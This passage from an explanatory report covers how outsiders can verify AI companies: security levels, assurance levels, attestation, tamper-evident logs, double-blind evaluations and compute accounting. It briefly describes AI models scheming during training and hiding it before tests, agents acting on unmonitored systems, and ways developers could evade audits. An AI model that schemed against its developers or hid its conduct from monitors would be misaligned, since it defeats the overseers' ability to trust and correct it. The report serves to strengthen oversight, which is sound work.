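| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
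| SL5 | The same agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

The levels define "protected" in a way that readers can compare across companies. A company could publish its level without revealing how its defences work. The report's security recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them, watching for disloyal insiders and paying outsiders to attempt a theft. According to the report, companies will probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

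A company can test a claim to have reached SL3 fairly easily by hiring ten good hackers for several months. No private firm can rehearse an attack by 1,000 government experts, so claims at the top two levels have to rest mostly on inspection of the design, perhaps with help from a friendly intelligence agency. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence at any level, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

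The budgets also date from 2024. AI models that are good at hacking could let ten people do work that then needed a hundred, so a company could drop a security level without changing its defenses.

### What ordinary certificates cover

Companies often answer questions about security by pointing to a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers how the controls were designed as of a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Companies generally show the full report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

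ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside certifier checks that a company identifies its risks, puts someone in charge of them and reviews the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

Both are useful evidence that a company does basic security tasks competently, such as closing the accounts of people who leave and recording who opens sensitive files. But the company chooses which parts of its business they cover, so a certificate for a chatbot may not include the servers that hold unreleased weights. Neither specifies an attacker the company must be able to stop or tests whether a model behaves safely. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies cover company-wide governance or whether a company follows its own safety framework.

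Before relying on a security certificate, a customer should ask which systems it covers. If it leaves out the training servers, it provides no evidence that unreleased weights are secure.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
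|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards or policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, and interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked tests, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
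| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, and compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, and full access for several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

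The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts company statements. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant for auditing a company or country that would cheat if it could. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and think governments might need it to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

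In January 2026 they rated AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Reviews since then have reached roughly AAL-2. METR's ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 resembles AAL-1, while its 11-week study of Anthropic and its new staff-level access there resemble AAL-2. The new access falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic's staff cannot share details of model architecture with METR, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Illinois's compulsory audits will be yearly, whereas AAL-3 requires continuous monitoring.

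Some reviews don't fit the scale neatly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. The investigators saw internal records that an AAL-1 audit might not include, but lacked the model access that AAL-1 requires.

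Progress towards the top levels has been small in scale and mostly in the tools an auditor would use, such as attestation, tamper-evident logs and compute accounting. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, on ways to evaluate AI without exposing either side's secrets.

### Proving which software a server runs

Attestation is signed evidence from computing hardware about which software it is running. It usually relies on an enclave, a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the server's operator cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process, which works roughly like this:

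1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature.
2. As the server starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and changing one character of the software produces a different one.
3. The person checking sends a random number. The chip signs the fingerprints together with that number, so the operator can't pass off an old report as new.
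4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones.
5. If they all match, the checker sends the data, encrypted so that only that enclave can open it.

A fingerprint is useful only if the checker knows which software produced it. The developer can publish the source code and a "reproducible build", a recipe that gives the same file every time, so that anyone can rebuild the software and compare fingerprints. Most users will never do this, but one person who finds and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

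Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, has used this idea since 2024. Apple puts the fingerprint of each version of its server software in a public log that it can add to but not edit, and makes the software available for researchers to inspect. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running a version in the log can read it. Apple could still write software that spies on users, but it would have to list that software publicly before any phone would send it requests.

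Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. In its technical brief, Google describes a chain of servers that check one another before passing data along, so a user relies on each server to have checked the next one properly.

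These services protect customers' data but provide no evidence about how a company trains its models or uses them internally. A company could use the same method to show that the model it deploys is the one it tested, by including the weights, filters and standing instructions in the fingerprint.

Attestation shows which program a server is running, but not whether that program works well. A server could prove that it runs a particular monitor even if the monitor misses half of all bad actions. Anyone checking the attestation also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which usually keeps the lowest layers of its software secret. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to cheat. This is less reassuring when one company does both jobs, as Apple does by running Private Cloud Compute on its own chips.

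### Logs that expose later edits

Apple's Private Cloud Compute depends on a log that the company cannot secretly alter. The same technique would work for records of monitoring alerts, training runs or incidents.

Suppose a company logs how many alerts its monitor raises each day. It computes each day's fingerprint by multiplying the previous day's fingerprint by 7, adding the day's alerts, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. Monday has 12 alerts and no earlier fingerprint, so its fingerprint is 12. Tuesday has 5 alerts, so its fingerprint is 7 × 12 + 5 = 89. Wednesday has 9 alerts, which gives 7 × 89 + 9 = 632 and a remainder of 50. Later, someone changes Tuesday's count from 5 to 4.

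| Day | Alerts | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Tuesday | 5, changed to 4 | 89 | 88 |
| Wednesday | 9 | 50 | 43 |
| Thursday | 3 | 62 | 13 |

The edit changes every later fingerprint. If the company gave a regulator the number 62 on Thursday, the regulator can tell that somebody has altered the log, even without a copy of it. The regulator has to receive the number before the edit, because otherwise the company could recalculate the whole chain undetected. This toy version has only 97 possible fingerprints, but a real system uses a hash with so many that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

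An auditor checking a single entry in a long chain might have to recalculate everything after it. A hash tree is quicker. The company takes the fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until one is left at the top. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so a million entries take 20 rounds.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the company hands over the entry and the 20 fingerprints it was paired with, one for each round. The auditor repeats the 20 combinations and compares the result with the published top fingerprint. With a standard 32-byte hash, the 20 fingerprints take up only 640 bytes. The auditor can confirm that the company logged a particular incident without reading the other 999,999 entries, which might contain research secrets or employees' messages. Outsiders should also compare the top fingerprints they receive,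 in case the company is showing different logs to different people.

None of this reveals an event that nobody recorded. OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach of the Medicare portal for up to 54 days, and even a perfect log would have had the same gap. A log also preserves any false entries made in it.

Outsiders can catch some omissions by comparing the log with a record that is harder for the company to falsify. For example, if a network provider counted 1.2 million connections from a group of agents and the company's log shows only 1 million, the company would need to explain the difference. Planting test events and checking whether they appear in the log would catch other gaps. But an agent that did something harmful on an unmonitored system with no outside connection might leave no trace in either record.

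### Audits inside protected hardware

Enclaves can also help auditors keep their test questions secret. Auditors usually have to send the questions to the company, and companies are reluctant to give auditors their models' weights. Leaked questions can inflate a model's score, and Trask and colleagues cite research that found signs of them in the training of about half of 31 models.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model without the auditor revealing the test to the company or the company revealing the model to the auditor. Each checks the enclave's attestation, then sends in its test or model in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result that links the score to fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, the customer's software can check that the model's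 fingerprint matches the published one. This would provide evidence that the tested model is the deployed one.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 questions from each of three benchmarks on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with a graphics chip and leaves out the cost of the enclave. The graphics chip was also about 110 times faster than the enclave.

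The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version. If a customer used the full version, the audit would therefore cover a slightly different model from theirs.

Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes much of this overhead. In August 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenMined and several partners announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, inside a single protected NVIDIA chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute, in 2024, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2,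 according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, which makes it hard to agree on what the enclave will run. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out its secret parts, as long as those parts use only basic operations from an approved list. None of the approved operations can send data out of the enclave. An auditor can then accept code without reading all of it.

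Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that double-blind evaluation removes the old choice between exposing the test and exposing the model. The pilot did not fully achieve this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor limited to the approved list, that outsiders could not reproduce individual builds of the operating system, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. AVERI therefore still had to rely partly on Google's word that Google couldn't see the questions.

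The public learned that the method can work but not how Gemini performed. AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Half of the technical paper's 30 authors work at Google, and Brundage is also an author. AVERI took no payment, according to MINT Research. Even so, an independent group should repeat the exercise before a regulator relies on it.

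### Accounting for computing power

A company could pass all these tests while training a more dangerous model elsewhere. Compute accounting is meant to catch this. An auditor counts the company's chips, works out how much computing they could have done, subtracts what the recorded jobs used and investigates the rest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and usually gets 40% of that speed in practice. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so in that time the company can perform

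100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

A training run of 10^26 operations would need about a third of the chips for all 90 days. If the records account for 90% of the capacity, the unexplained 10% is too small to hide such a run in that time. But if 10% goes unexplained for a year, it adds up to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is enough to hide one. An auditor who checked each quarter separately could miss a slow run, so the unexplained amounts have to be added up across quarters.

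The company could also disguise training as ordinary customer use. Large-scale training usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly at high speed, so network records can help tell the two apart. Chips that the company never declared, or that it rented under another name, are harder to find. Invoices from chip makers and cloud companies, electricity records, and tips from employees would help. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing power and having auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering.

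Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that effective compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take a company's figures on trust.

Even a complete list of training runs would show only how large they were. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research argues that a model may start scheming against its developers partway through training and then learn to hide it before the final tests. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. This would give outsiders some of the company's most valuable secrets.

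### What inspection costs and what it can leak

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. These are modest sums for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, but they might deter a small developer.

Protected hardware now adds little to the cost of computing. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that its newer ones reach up to 98% of their normal speed with protection on. However, NVIDIA's protection can link at most eight chips, and companies train frontier models on tens of thousands. In the Gemini pilot, the larger expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and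 code review, according to MINT Research. Automation will not easily reduce that time until there are standard contracts.

The more serious drawback is that every inspection gives someone else access to an AI company's secrets. A thief who can't break into the company might break into its auditor instead. Goyal and colleagues note that even an auditor with only API access could work out details of the model's design, extract some of its training data or use its answers to train a rival.

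Enclaves reduce these risks but can also fail. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also gives attackers more places to steal the model, because breaking into any one enclave exposes everything inside it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises, giving them monitored devices, and dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. These measures make a leak less damaging, but auditors who each see only one part may miss a problem that involves several.

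A company can also reduce the risk by giving auditors only the access that a particular question requires. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small AI auditors with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. When the AI auditors measured whether a model treated two groups of people differently, asking it more questions helped more than seeing its internal workings. When they tried to catch a large language model lying, seeing one layer of its internal activity was crucial, while additional data and computing power helped a little.

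Deeper access mattered most for catching a developer who cheated by passing off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. The researchers tested this on 1,500 very simple models, so the result may not hold for a frontier model. If it does, a company worried about leaks could reasonably let an auditor ask more questions instead of giving deeper access when the audit is about bias. More questions would be a poor substitute for deeper access in detecting cheating.
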